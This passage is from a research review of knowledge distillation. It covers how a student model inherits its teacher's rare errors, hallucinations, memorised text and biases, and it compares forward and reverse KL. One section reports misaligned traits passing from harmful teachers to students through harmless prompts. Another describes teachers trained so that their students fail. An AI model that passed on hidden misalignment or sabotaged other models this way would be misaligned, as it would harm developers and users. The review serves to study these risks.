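| Forward KL | 682 | 497 |
| Forward KL, shrunk at the error token | 352 | 0 |

So a larger gradient at this one decision is enough to make reverse KL pass on the error, at least for these two pairs of models on this kind of task. In the Llama pair, forward KL passed on the error only with this larger gradient. In the Qwen3 pair, about half of forward KL's effect remained without it, because forward KL's updates elsewhere in the text also pushed the student towards stopping early.

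Small changes to the reverse KL loss can be enough to pass on the teacher's error. Tripling the loss's gradient at the error token made the error appear in 7.2 per cent of the Qwen3 student's samples. A loss of 95 per cent reverse KL and 5 per cent forward KL raised the error rate by 9.6 points, so a developer who adds a little forward KL for other reasons may also cause the student to learn the teacher's rare errors.

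### When errors pass under reverse KL

Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. Li and colleagues ran the Qwen3 experiment five times longer, for 210 steps, with eight random seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random choices). Three of the eight students acquired the error and were making it in 17 to 20 per cent of samples by the end, about the teacher's rate. The other five made it in at most one sample in 800 in every test. All five students trained with reverse KL computed over the whole vocabulary acquired the error by step 84.

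Results also varied by model family. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 students acquired the error, but only one of 24 Llama students did, and Li and colleagues could not explain the difference. A developer who tests a single short run could easily see no sign of the error and conclude that it doesn't transfer.

A student can pick up an error much faster if it already makes that error, even very rarely. One Qwen3 student stopped early in 0.11 per cent of its samples at the start, and that rate rose by 11.7 percentage points within 42 steps of reverse KL. The rate for another, which started at 0.05 per cent, rose by only 1.0 point. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, the threshold for the faster rise was between 0.09 and 0.33 per cent.

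A student can also pick up a teacher's rare error while learning a related common decision. Li and colleagues started with a student that often ran past the end of the list and never stopped early. Training with reverse KL corrected the overrun by making the student more likely to close the list, but the student also began closing it early, after seven items, in 9 per cent of its samples. When the teacher always closed the list in the right place, training corrected the overrun just as completely, and the student almost never stopped early.

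Errors that get through can also grow beyond the teacher's own rate. A method called ExOPD rewards the student for going further than its teacher, in whatever direction the teacher differs from the student's starting point. It has a setting, λ, which is 1 for ordinary reverse KL and larger for extrapolation. If p₀ is the student's starting probability, the new target is

$$\operatorname{logit} q_\lambda = \lambda \operatorname{logit} q - (\lambda - 1)\operatorname{logit} p_0$$

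With a teacher probability of 0.2, a starting student probability of 0.01 and λ = 1.4, the extrapolated log-odds are 1.4 × (−1.386) − 0.4 × (−4.595) = −0.10, or a probability of 0.47. In the experiment, the student that started at 1.3 per cent rose by 48.1 points with λ at 1.4 and by 19.8 points without extrapolation. The student that used to overrun the list rose by 94.6 points with extrapolation and by 9.0 without. If the error hadn't already begun to pass to the student, extrapolation usually had no effect within 42 steps, although one of three Qwen3.5 students reached about 71 per cent.

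The experimenters planted the errors in these results, and each error was decided at a single token. A teacher's natural habits may pass more easily. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, Li and colleagues listed 1,248 of the teacher's characteristic words and phrases that were absent from 1,024 samples of the student's earlier writing. After 30 large steps of reverse KL, the gap between student and teacher had closed by 97 per cent for the median phrase. How rare a phrase had been in the student's writing made almost no difference. Most of the phrases combined words the student already used, so each token may have been fairly likely even though the whole phrase had not appeared in the samples.

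Broad traits can also pass under reverse KL. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*) trained teachers to give harmful responses, such as bad medical advice, then distilled them into well-behaved students using only harmless prompts. The students became misaligned (unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful) even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored their tokens. The effect was stronger than with ordinary training on the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues suggest that a trait like this is transmitted through decisions the student makes often, as early stopping was through the correction of overruns.

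### Wrong answers that the student wrote first

On-policy distillation can also leave a student's own mistakes in place or make them worse. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a capable student only on mathematics problems that it often failed. The student's mismatch with the teacher kept shrinking, but its accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. They attribute this to the problem illustrated by the ice-cube puzzle, that after a wrong step, the teacher scores what follows as a continuation of that step.

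The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because many of the tests used only 30 problems and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0 and 46.7 per cent across repeats of the same test. A weaker student training on easier problems did improve, from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent.

Armandpour and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they compared each teacher's guidance with the change that would most increase the student's chance of a correct answer. The guidance matched that change better on responses that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a right one, though the match was weak in both cases. They measured the guidance without training on it and used mainly short reading and multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain why their result differs. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, students gained at least as much from problems their teacher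 failed as from problems it solved, which also counts against a general rule.

### Reverse KL also holds back facts

For every forward-KL student that carried the planted error on the list-scoring and database tasks, Li and colleagues found a reverse-KL student that made the error far less often and scored at most one point lower on the task. On other tasks, reverse KL has a drawback, because it also makes it harder for the student to learn new facts.

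Tang and Yang (2026) used random tables of digits as artificial facts in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, so that a student could reliably give the right entry only if it had learned it. The teacher had learned five tables that were new to the student. When the student trained on its own text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised its accuracy on those tables from 10.95 to 54.10 per cent for Qwen3 and from 32.95 to 94.10 per cent for Gemma 2. Forward KL gave about the same results when the teacher wrote the text.

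Skills passed to the student with either reverse or forward KL. Tang and Yang also distilled a teacher that could combine known facts in branching calculations, which the student could hardly do before distillation. The Qwen3 student reached 76.8 per cent on new kinds of branching calculation with reverse KL and 76.4 with forward KL. Presumably the student already gave each individual step a reasonable probability and only had to learn which one to take. Results on real questions were similar. Reverse KL raised a student's score on competition mathematics from 17.41 to 23.88 per cent, but its score on questions about events of 2026 fell from 11.25 to 9.64, although its teacher scored 84.55.

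Stylistic habits show a similar split. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, independently varied the direction of the KL and whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. In one test, they told the teacher to reason only in Spanish and distilled it into a student that normally answered science questions in English. The student switched almost completely to Spanish in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where it trained on its own text with reverse KL, it mostly kept to English.

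So reverse KL did not protect the student when the teacher wrote the text. The student-probability factor may explain this, because after several words of Spanish, even a student that would never have started in Spanish gives the next Spanish word a high probability. Li and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL only on the student's own text, so their main result doesn't extend to offline distillation with reverse KL.

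Piskorz and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the exception: the teacher still gives English some probability when the response is in English, so a mode-seeking student can match that part of the teacher's distribution and ignore the Spanish. But training with forward KL passed on the Spanish even on text the student wrote, so the teacher must have given Spanish substantial probability there too. This result fits the student-probability account at least as well. If that account is right, longer training might eventually have passed on the Spanish.

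Piskorz and colleagues also found forward KL more dependable in their main experiments, on medicine, science and arithmetic. Depending on the learning rate and the source of the text, average accuracy ranged from 71 to 73 per cent with forward KL and from 35 to 72 per cent with reverse KL. So a developer who chooses reverse KL to keep out rare errors may have to tune training more carefully.

### How an inherited error can escape testing

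Developers often test models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and this can hide an inherited error. After forward-KL training, the Qwen3 students stopped early in about 13 per cent of their sampled answers, yet 99.7 per cent of their greedy answers were valid. Continuing the list was more probable than stopping, so greedy decoding almost always continued. Users of a service that samples its answers would have seen the error regularly. In the Llama and Olmo 3 students, greedy validity fell by a few percentage points, so greedy tests sometimes reveal the error.

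Researchers can also choose a bad checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Li and colleagues collected 13 groups of checkpoints that each contained a healthy one, with at least 80 per cent valid outputs, and a failing one, with fewer than half. When they chose the checkpoint with the best ranking quality on readable outputs alone, they picked a failing one in 8 of the 13 groups, compared with about 30 per cent of the time for random choice. When they repaired broken lists before scoring them, they picked a failing one in 4 groups, about the same as chance. When they scored every invalid output as zero, they never picked a failing one. Thirteen groups are too few to show that scoring only readable outputs is worse than chance, but it clearly isn't safe.

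The length limit on answers can also distort a comparison. Extrapolation made mathematics answers longer. When answers were cut off at about 16,000 tokens, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered average accuracy on two years of AIME problems from 37.3 to 32.1 per cent. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the same change raised accuracy from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent.

Li and colleagues recommend measuring how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors before distillation, and checking sampled answers afterwards. This takes more samples than a routine test provides. In the Qwen3 pair, reverse KL could pass on an error that the student already made in only 0.1 per cent of its answers. A tester needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that rare at least once.

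## Do students inherit their teacher's hallucinations?

An experimenter who plants an error in a teacher knows what to look for in the student. Hallucinations are harder to trace because a student can learn to make false statements even when all of its teacher's statements are true.

The simplest way for a student to acquire a hallucination is to copy it from its teacher. If the teacher writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the student learns that sentence like any other. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this "garbage in, garbage out" and cites several studies in which language models repeated errors from their training text.

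A student can also learn to guess from a teacher whose answers are all correct. Suppose a teacher correctly answers questions about the birthdays of thousands of minor politicians, and the student could answer hardly any of them before distillation. The student may memorise the dates in its training text, but for other politicians it learns only to answer with a date. The teacher never wrote "I don't know", so the student doesn't learn to write it either. If it picks dates at random, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

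### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Leo Gao, contains an early version of this argument. Gao was writing about models that imitate people. If a person knows something that the model doesn't, the model imitates that person best by averaging over everything the missing information could be:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

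Here x is the text and h is the missing information, such as a birthday. Sampling text from P(x) is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as if the guess were a fact. The model's text therefore sounds as sure as the person's, with no sign that h was guessed. Gao also described the opposite problem, in which a model that has more information than the person learns to act as if it had less.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk that the news site The Decoder summarised. His example was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model has no information about the film, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer questions without the relevant knowledge. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more often.

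Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that because the teacher and student know different facts, distillation teaches the student to answer some questions it should decline, and may teach it to decline others it could have answered. He limited the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. He expected imitation to work well for tasks that supply the relevant text, such as summarising an article.

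One commenter on Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so the model may learn the new fact. That is a fair point about questions in the training set, but it doesn't cover questions about other facts. Another commenter cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models fine-tuned on written answers hallucinated less than the models they started from. So imitation doesn't always increase hallucination overall, even if it teaches some guessing.

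Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for training text that contains no errors, and mention distillation as an example of training on such question-and-answer text. They consider arbitrary facts, like birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. With at least 99 per cent probability, the model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

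N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, s is the share of examples whose question appears only once, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. The share s matters because it is a good estimate of how often the model will get a question that wasn't in its training data.

With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and one-off questions making up 20 per cent of the examples, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18 per cent minus δ. A student could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" more often than its teacher. But then it would imitate the teacher less well, and ordinary training would push it back towards answering.

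### New facts can damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the guessing argument against other explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on the correct answers to 8,000 questions it already answered reliably and 8,000 it never got right. Then they tested it on other questions it had answered reliably before training.

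The model's accuracy on those test questions peaked at 93 per cent while it was learning the question format, then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy finished at 95.8 per cent. So training the model on true facts it didn't already know caused it to get questions wrong that it had once got right.

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but a million city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any number tested. This suggests that the cause is not a learned habit of answering without knowledge, since any unfamiliar fact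 should then do about the same damage.

They also tested sets of 10,000 places whose names fell between these extremes. The similarity column shows how similar, before training, the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like names, two tokens replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
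| City-like names, one token replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is the main cause. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names in similar ways. In their simplified model of memory, the risk of forgetting a fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to that fact.

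The model fits the results loosely. Given the similarities in the table, it predicts that a million codes (1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000) should do more damage than 10,000 city-like names (10,000 × 0.71², or about 5,000), but the codes did less. Kaplan and colleagues describe the model as qualitative.

The experiment leaves Schulman's prediction largely untested. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. Schulman was concerned with questions whose answers the model never knew, where it should say that it doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues' results make guessing an unlikely explanation for lost knowledge, but a student could lose old facts through interference and also learn to guess about others.

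The test closest to actual distillation used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by another language model, which is the kind of data Schulman had in mind. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the model's accuracy on known facts from 82.0 to 79.5 per cent. That loss was small compared with the increase in how often a judge preferred the model's answers, from 38.8 to 50.5 per cent of the time.

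Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage by using an earlier copy of the model as its teacher. They saved the copy early in training, before the model had learned any new facts, and added a forward-KL penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. In the experiment with 8,000 new facts, this cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all of the facts. On Alpaca, accuracy on known facts ended at 85.2 per cent, higher than it started.

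Another remedy was to train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Accuracy on known facts stayed at 93.1 per cent, but the model learned only 1 per cent of the new facts. Tang and Yang found that a student trained on its own text with reverse KL also learns few of its teacher's facts. Such a student may therefore lose fewer of its own, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test that.

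### Translators that memorise their teacher's text

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in each of five translation directions, such as German to English and French to German. Each teacher then translated all the source sentences in its training data, and a smaller student trained on those translations. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the original translations.

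The students translated better than the baselines overall, but they also memorised more. They reproduced original translations word for word 3.4 per cent more often than the baselines, even though they had never trained on them directly. They had seen about 18 per cent of the originals in their teachers' output, where the teachers had reproduced them exactly.

The gap was much larger for what Dankers and Raunak call extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the full translation after seeing no more than three quarters of the source. Given a Polish phrase that mentions only a team representing Trinidad and Tobago, both teacher and student wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", because the missing part of the original phrase was about football. Such cases made up a larger share of the translations that each model reproduced exactly for students than for baselines, a relative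 increase of 57 per cent.

The students also hallucinated more than the baselines. They gave the same translation for at least five different sources 13.8 per cent more often. Loops, in which a model repeats a pair of words at least ten times, were 31 per cent more common, although that figure varied widely between languages and there was no increase in Polish-to-English translation.

Copying could explain the first of these, since the teachers reused translations for unrelated sources even more often than the students did. It doesn't explain the loops, because the teachers looped less than either of the smaller models. It also doesn't explain why one student added the web address AmarillasLatinas.net when translating the shortened sentence "Electrical industry in Dominican" into German. The full source sentence contained the address, so the teacher correctly included it in the training translation.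 When given the shortened sentence, the teacher left the address out. The student reproduced part of a correct translation it had learned, in a place where it didn't belong.

Of the students' extractively memorised translations, 59 per cent came from text the teacher had generated and 41 per cent came from the original data.

However, the students did not copy everything. Some of the original sentence pairs were badly matched, such as a French sentence about one cheese paired with a German sentence about another. On source sentences from pairs like these, the students translated better than both their teachers and the baselines. They also reproduced very little of their teachers' low-confidence output. This fits what Nagarajan and colleagues found earlier, that distillation makes weak patterns weaker, including many wrong labels.

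Dankers and Raunak's remedy, Adaptive-SeqKD, fine-tunes the teacher before it generates the student's training text. The fine-tuning runs for 200 steps on 500,000 of the teacher's own training examples. Each example has a source longer than five tokens and a translation that the teacher already reproduces almost exactly and with high confidence. The method selects these examples using the teacher's own scores, so it needs no outside measure of quality.

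Students of the adjusted teachers looped 59 per cent less than ordinary students, with almost no change in translation quality. Their extractive memorisation fell by 24 per cent on average, but this varied by 24 points either way, so that benefit is much less certain. Fine-tuning teachers on random examples made no clear difference to looping.

A simpler change also reduced looping. In the main experiment, the teacher wrote its translations by greedy decoding. When it instead kept several candidate translations and chose among them at the end, its students looped less than the baselines. The increase in looping therefore seems to depend partly on how the teacher generates its text. All the models were specialised for translation, and Dankers and Raunak caution that the results may not carry over to distillation from large language models.

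### Soft targets and summaries

Distillation can also reduce hallucination. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* that hard targets make a model overconfident because they treat only one next word as correct, even when many would be reasonable, as after "The student did well in".

Students from three model families were fine-tuned on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers. One version of each student learned from the written answers alone, and the other learned from the same answers plus the teacher's probabilities, with a setting that controlled how much weight those probabilities had. The distilled Llama 2 student also trained on answers that its teacher had written, so its results don't isolate the effect of the teacher's probabilities. Both versions then summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, two collections that neither had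 trained on.

Two automatic measures checked the summaries for unsupported content. Factual consistency uses a model that predicts whether the article supports the summary. Factual rate uses a classifier based on how much the summarising model attended to the article while writing. Each cell below gives the score without the teacher, then the score at the highest teacher weight that Nguyen and colleagues report for that family. Higher scores are better.

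| Student and teacher | Consistency, XSum | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSum | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 73.8 → 76.2 | 86.3 → 87.7 | 91.2 → 89.7 | 94.8 → 93.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 79.2 → 80.9 | 93.5 → 93.8 | 59.1 → 59.6 | 80.7 → 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 76.0 → 77.6 | 92.3 → 92.5 | 71.6 → 73.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 |

Consistency improved in all six comparisons, but factual rate improved in only three. Many of the changes are no larger than the variation between training settings. With a low teacher weight, the Llama 3.1 student's consistency stayed the same or dropped slightly. The mixed results for factual rate are harder to dismiss because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the metric was designed specifically to detect hallucination.

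These results are compatible with the translation study, which made a different comparison. Dankers and Raunak replaced the original text with the teacher's text. Nguyen and colleagues kept the written answers and added the teacher's probabilities (and, for Llama 2, its text), so their experiment can't show whether training on a teacher's probabilities causes fewer hallucinations than training on text sampled from that teacher. Summarising also supplies the facts, so a student needs to guess less, and imitation should do little harm here if Goldberg's argument is right.

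The benefit also depends on the teacher's confidence being reasonable. A teacher that gives a false token a probability of 0.99 provides almost the same target as a written answer containing that token.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Two studies from May 2025 tested students of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The company DeepSeek made these students by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of R1's text.

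Li and Ng (2025) used three tests in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart, HalluQA, contain questions that invite false answers. For the HaluEval questions, the model must choose which of two answers is correct. The table shows the percentage of untruthful or incorrect responses.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 61.6 | 68.0 |
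| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6 | 63.3 | 87.8 |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 91.2 | 85.4 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 54.8 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

The distilled models did much worse than both their teacher and the ordinary chat models of the same size. But lack of knowledge can't fully explain the HaluEval figures, since random guessing would be wrong only half the time. Many of the responses counted as hallucinations may have contained no usable choice.

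Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found smaller losses. They compared the distilled models with the models DeepSeek had started from, which are a better baseline than chat models. They measured the percentage of correct answers on two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA.

| Starting model | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
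|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

A model can fail by giving no answer as well as by hallucinating, so its accuracy does not exactly measure how often it hallucinates. Yao and colleagues found that some wrong responses repeated the same flawed idea in different words, sometimes until the model ran out of space. Such repetition occurred in 17.9 per cent of the wrong TriviaQA responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1.

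Neither study separates the effect of distillation from that of long reasoning, because the distilled models learned to reason at length by training on another model's text. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models and ran no controlled training. A controlled experiment could distil short answers from R1 into one copy of a model and train another copy to reason at length without R1's text.

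The evidence on whether long reasoning causes hallucination is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that four models trained to reason by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts. R1 scored 28.5 per cent on SimpleQA, against 23.8 for DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model. These results suggest that long reasoning need not cause hallucination. But R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three of Li and Ng's tests, so long reasoning might account for part of the harm to its students. Neither study checked whether the students repeated R1's false statements, so they don't show how much of the students' hallucination came from copying.

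### Teachers built to mislead

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, have more direct evidence that a student's failures can come from its teacher, because they changed the teacher on purpose. They used reinforcement learning to produce teachers that were either easier or harder to learn from, with this objective:

$$\text{task reward} - \beta\,\text{KL}(\text{new teacher} \,\|\, \text{original teacher}) + \eta\,\text{KL}(\text{new teacher} \,\|\, \text{small model})$$

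The first two terms keep the teacher accurate and close to its original behaviour. A positive η rewards the teacher for moving away from a small model, which makes it harder for small students to imitate. A developer could use this to stop competitors from distilling its model without permission. A negative η rewards the teacher for moving closer to the small model.

A teacher can stay as accurate as before and still make its student much less accurate. With η at 1, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher still scored about 84 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but its 1.7-billion-parameter student fell from 74.4 to 26.3 per cent. With η at −1, the student rose to 79.2 per cent, and with the unmodified teacher it stayed at about 74 per cent.

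Zhan and colleagues then looked at questions that the ruined students had usually answered correctly before distillation. They found three kinds of failure, and the evidence linking each one to the teacher varies:

- **Confident false statements.** On knowledge questions, the students wrote fluent answers that were false or made no sense. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards teachers for guessing and that distillation passes on the habit, but this is a hypothesis. They point to a large gap between how often at least one of 16 answers was right and how often the most common answer was. The students had similar gaps before distillation, though. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the Gemma 3 student's gap actually shrank from 37 points to 26.
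- **Abandoned right answers.** The students reached a correct answer, began checking it unnecessarily and switched to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same point, they kept the correct answer 89 to 95 per cent of the time. The students were therefore not copying a mistake that the teachers usually made, though training on the teachers' probabilities had still made them unstable.
- **Repetition and broken formatting.** The students repeated words or phrases and sometimes changed how they labelled their answers. Zhan and colleagues blame small mismatches on improbable tokens, which build up over a long response, but they did not isolate this cause.

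They also measured how often a teacher's scores favour a wrong response, by checking whether a student's correct or incorrect response to the same question had the lower total mismatch with the teacher. With ordinary teachers, the incorrect response had the lower mismatch on 22 to 66 per cent of questions, depending on the models and the subject. On SuperGPQA, a test of specialised knowledge, the figure rose with the size of the Qwen3 teacher, from 59.7 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 65.6 per cent at 32 billion. Because the mismatch adds up over the whole response, a correct response may sometimes have the higher total only because it is longer.

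Making the Gemma teacher harder to learn from raised this figure from 22.8 to 38.5 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, which fits the idea that misleading scores harmed the student. But on MMLU-Pro, the same change barely affected the Qwen3 teacher's figure, which went from 47.6 to 47.2 per cent, while its student's accuracy fell from 29.7 to 12.3 per cent, so something else about that teacher must have caused most of the drop.

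## Do students inherit their teacher's biases or amplify them?

A teacher's bias can be a consistent tilt towards a shortcut, a social group or a favoured kind of response. In principle, a student should inherit such a tilt at roughly its original strength. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, analyse image classifiers that train partly on a teacher's probabilities and partly on true labels. The student's target for an input x is then

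$$\lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, T(x)$$

where y puts all the probability on the true label, T(x) is the teacher's list of probabilities and λ is the weight on the true label. They prove that if the student gets close to this target on every input, its predictions follow the pattern of its teacher's, shifted towards the true labels.

Suppose a teacher gives a photo of a duck in a field a 0.9 probability of being a landbird. If λ, the weight on the true label, is 0, the student's target is also 0.9. If λ is 0.5, the target is 0.45, and a student that matches it classifies the duck correctly. Neither target is more biased than the teacher, so a student that is clearly more biased must have failed to match its target.

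### How a small student loses the exceptions

One reason a student can amplify its teacher's bias is that it is smaller. Suppose 95 of 100 bird photos have the usual background (ducks on water, sparrows on land) and 5 have the opposite one. The teacher recognises birds fairly well, so it gets all 95 ordinary photos and 4 of the 5 exceptions right. The student is too small to recognise birds reliably but can easily tell water from land, so it answers by the background alone and gets all 5 exceptions wrong.

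This student uses only the background to classify photos, whereas its teacher relied on it slightly. As a result, the student gets all the exceptions wrong, while the teacher got 20 per cent of them wrong. The two still agree on 96 of the 100 photos, so the distillation looks successful if judged by agreement alone.

Nagarajan and colleagues' finding that distillation weakens weak patterns is consistent with this, since exceptions are usually weak patterns. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar process in text. Examples that bear on truthfulness or ethics may be rare in the training data, and a small student may favour the patterns that are most common there. That could explain how a student keeps its teacher's general performance while becoming less trustworthy, but their experiments repair such students and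 don't test this explanation.

### Debiased teachers and their students

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, ran a large test of whether resistance to shortcuts survives distillation. They used two language tasks and two image tasks:

- MNLI: judging whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to say yes if the sentences share most of their words.
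- QQP: judging whether two questions mean the same thing.
- CelebA: classifying photos of celebrities' faces.
- Waterbirds: telling waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut.

Cheng and colleagues trained teachers with eight debiasing methods, which discourage a model from relying on shortcuts, and distilled them into students of the same size or smaller. The models came from four families (BERT and T5 for text, ResNet and ViT for images), each in five sizes. The researchers tested each model on ordinary examples and on examples where the shortcut fails. For images, they measured performance on the latter by the accuracy on the worst-performing group.

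Students were more biased than their debiased teachers. On average, teacher and student differed by 5.1 points on ordinary examples and by 7.3 points on examples where the shortcut fails. Students usually agreed with their teachers on examples like those in training but often disagreed on unfamiliar ones. The middle and later layers of the two networks also responded less similarly to unfamiliar examples. The smallest students, however, agreed with their teachers more on unfamiliar examples than on familiar ones.

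A larger teacher didn't reliably help. In one comparison without debiasing, a larger teacher widened the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points between ordinary examples and examples where the shortcut fails.

A small model may be more biased than a large one however it learns, so the student's extra bias may not all come from distillation. Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the student's size with the same debiasing methods but no teacher. On examples where the shortcut fails, these models differed from the distilled students by only 0.7 points, so most of the students' 7.3-point difference from the teacher seems to come from their size. Distillation did widen the gap between ordinary examples and those where the shortcut fails, but mainly by raising accuracy on the ordinary ones. Whether that counts as more bias depends on whether one judges bias by the gap or by accuracy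 where the shortcut fails.

Three changes brought students closer to their teachers. Better training data for both models cut the difference between them from 7.3 to 5.4 points on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Distilling in steps, through models of gradually decreasing size, cut it to 5.9, and starting the student from its teacher's weights cut it to 6.5. Imperfect copying also sometimes helped, since some students answered correctly where their teachers had relied on the shortcut.

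### Better on average, worse on the hardest classes

Distillation can harm a group even when the student is as large as its teacher. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes, and distilled it into a new model of the same design. The student's average accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the true labels alone, but its accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower. Ten classes make up 1 per cent of the average, so a 2.6-point drop in their accuracy lowers the average by only 0.026 points.

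The pattern varied between data sets. Each row below shows the change compared with training without a teacher. In the "uneven" sets, some classes have very few photos.

| Data | Average accuracy | Hardest classes or groups |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.4 | −2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 | +3.3 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst class) |
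| Adult (census records) | +3.1 | −5.9 (Asian men), −2.4 (Black women) |

So rarity alone doesn't determine whether distillation harms a class, since the hardest class in the uneven CIFAR-10 improved. Lukasik and colleagues trace the harm to classes where the teacher is confidently wrong. They sorted the classes in the uneven CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class more probability than the right one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher.

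In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) later tested each class separately, with five training runs per setting. They report that distillation significantly affects as many as 41 per cent of classes, which can include classes where accuracy improved. For one pair of ImageNet models, accuracy on 314 of the 1,000 classes, relative to each model's overall accuracy, differed significantly between teacher and student. Only 77 classes differed between the distilled student and the same student trained without a teacher. With a significance threshold of 0.05 for each class, about 50 would differ by chance, so 77 is weak evidence of an effect.

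### When distillation reduces a bias

The same experiments also provide some of the best evidence that distillation can reduce bias. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou varied the temperature, a training setting that makes the teacher's probabilities more even as it rises. Using data that included face photos and posts labelled for hate speech, they compared how often a model gave each social group a positive prediction and how often it was right or wrong about each group. Distilled students treated groups more equally than students trained without a teacher, and more so as the temperature rose. At high temperatures, some were fairer than their teachers. The benefit did not hold at extreme temperatures of 20 and above, and the fairest student was not always the most accurate.

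This fits Lukasik and colleagues' explanation of the harm. If the teacher's confident errors cause the damage, then evening out its probabilities or giving more weight to the true labels should reduce it. They adjusted the weight class by class, relying more on the true labels where the teacher was unreliable. In many cases, this improved accuracy on the hardest classes while roughly keeping the gain in average accuracy.

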